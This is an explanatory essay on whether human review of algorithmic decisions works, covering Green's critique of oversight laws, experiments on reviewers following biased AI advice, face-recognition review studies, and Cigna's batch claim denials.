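Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches and objected to each:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A superficial human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
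| Let a person override the software | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and explanations and training don't reliably help |

Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding software's recommendations to release defendants before trial. Green argues that it is unreasonable to ask staff to recognise the software's mistakes when agencies adopt it because they expect it to predict better than those staff.

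Green also argues that these policies legitimize bad systems. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

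Green's evidence that reviewers perform badly is stronger than his evidence that the policies cause harm. He shows that officials use human oversight to defend controversial software, but he doesn't measure how many would have rejected the software without that oversight.

### The operator who absorbs the blame

Another risk is that the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators who had to work with confusing instruments.

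Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The detectives still deserved some of the blame, since they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, but they didn't choose the software. If the law names only the final reviewer as the safeguard, the people who bought an unreliable system have less reason to replace it.

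### Experiments with biased advice

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what such review achieves in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 Americans to choose three of five job candidates. Two white men and two non-white men had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose more candidates from one group than the other.

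| AI advice for high-status jobs | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% |
| Always favours non-white candidates | 9% |

Even participants who rated the advice as poor often moved towards it. But the candidates were about equally good, so the advice was an easy way to break a tie. The results don't show that recruiters would accept a much worse candidate on an AI's recommendation.

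Bias of this kind is also hard to see in a single case. An AI's recommendation of two white men for one job may be justified, and only a comparison across many jobs would expose the pattern. The Georgia researchers needed hundreds of murder cases to detect the effect of the victim's race. Even a careful reviewer can't make such a comparison when they see one application at a time.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany for a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest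 had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Despite this warning, they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Participants without AI favoured women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

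These professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They still let much of the discrimination through, although some regulators treat frequent disagreement with software as a sign of meaningful oversight. The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

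### Where reviewers did better

People catch some errors more often than others. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its settings*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including false matches that commercial software would have accepted. Reviewers recognised about 91% of the false matches from the lowest security range and 79% of those from the highest, where the faces were more alike.

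People have a natural ability to compare faces. The researchers also hid the software's verdict, so participants could not defer to it. Real reviewers usually know that the software has found a match, and may do worse.

Participants also rejected a third of the true matches. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 matches were false, reviewers would catch about eight and wrongly reject about 327 of the 990 true ones. Reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes in practice, because the researchers chose especially difficult pairs. Participants may also have been too suspicious because three-quarters of the pairs were false matches.

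A system can be safer even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. In a million comparisons between different people, about 900 would fall in the lowest security range and nine in the highest. Reviewers would miss about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. An agency that chose a looser setting to make its reviewers look more effective would let through many more errors.

Review also helped in recruitment. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better. The candidates that recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without AI scored 0.813, and combining both methods produced the fairest selection.

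*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined debt cases that courts can decide without hearing from the debtor. Reviewers checked seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim was too old. On six of them, reviewers with AI help were more accurate than people working alone. They were also one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, despite a slight tendency to accept its mistakes. On the other requirement, they were about as accurate as people working alone.

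Reviewers seem most useful when they know something the software doesn't. Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many faulty risk scores. They could also consider what a caller had reported about the family. Individual skill matters too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites evidence that some judges outperform the software. An agency could test its staff and assign reviews to those who do better than the software.

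### Whether review makes a decision seem fairer

If human review mainly legitimizes decisions, people should judge the same decision as fairer when they learn that a person reviewed it. Experiments only partly support this prediction.

*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made identical ones, and thought the algorithm had ignored important information about the employee. This suggests that human involvement can be reassuring, but the study compared algorithms with human decision-makers, not with human reviewers.

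Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested review more directly in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They described automated loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the result. Explanations and the chance to contest improved people's views of the process. They found no evidence that oversight did, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also warns that the mere presence of an overseer may not make a system seem fairer.

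Oversight may reassure the people who use the software. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. People were seven percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and their final decisions were less accurate than if they had delegated completely.

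In that experiment, a safeguard increased use of the algorithm and made the results worse. The experiment was only an online task, and Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between these effects to depend on the reviewer's expertise and the quality of the software. But the result fits the Steikers' argument that safeguards reassure the people who make the decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

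In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it. When claims didn't match, a doctor could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

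At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The company may be right that many of the denials were correct, because checking whether two codes match doesn't require much medical judgment. If so, the doctor's signature added little except the impression that someone had considered the patient.

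An insurer can reverse a denial by paying the claim, but usually does so only if the patient appeals. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate and always won, 95% of the wrongful denials would stand.

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, rather than AI, to make any denial based on medical necessity. This part of the law would have changed little at Cigna, where doctors already signed the denials. The law also requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum review time, so regulators would have to inspect the insurer's records to find out whether doctors were complying.

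*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends this kind of inspection. An auditor would check how long reviews take, whether reviewers have the authority to reject the software's output, and how often and why they do. The auditor would also read individual cases, because rejection rates alone can mislead.

### Testing the system, and keeping a reviewer

Green would make agencies prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. If it wanted people and software to work together, it would test the combination in a laboratory, ideally first with members of the public and then with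 the staff who would use it. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. The agency would then monitor how staff used it.

None of the policies Green studied required such tests. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, proposes adding them to the European law. The tests would give regulators an estimate of the catch rate, which Article 14 doesn't require. But Green's proposal is largely another procedure, and an agency that wants a system could design an easy test or send a council more paperwork than it can read. The bans are less vulnerable to this because they don't depend on anyone reading a report.

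Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues list accountability and reasoning that people can challenge among the reasons to keep a human involved. A rejected applicant can ask a named person for reasons, and a court can question that person. Yurrita's results suggest that people value the chance to contest a decision. Even if reviewers overlook most errors, their recorded objections could also help an agency find faults in its software.

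These benefits depend on how the agency treats the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it doesn't damage their careers. Without that protection, naming a reviewer may only provide someone to blame. An appeal should also go to someone who didn't approve the original decision, because the person who did has a reason to defend it.

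Green answers that even excellent oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose. His objection is strongest for systems that would be harmful even if they were accurate, such as mass surveillance. For an ordinary lending or insurance program, the reply to Green gives good reason to keep a reviewer but little reason to adopt software that nobody would trust without one. That reply is also weaker when the harm is irreversible, because an appeal would come too late.
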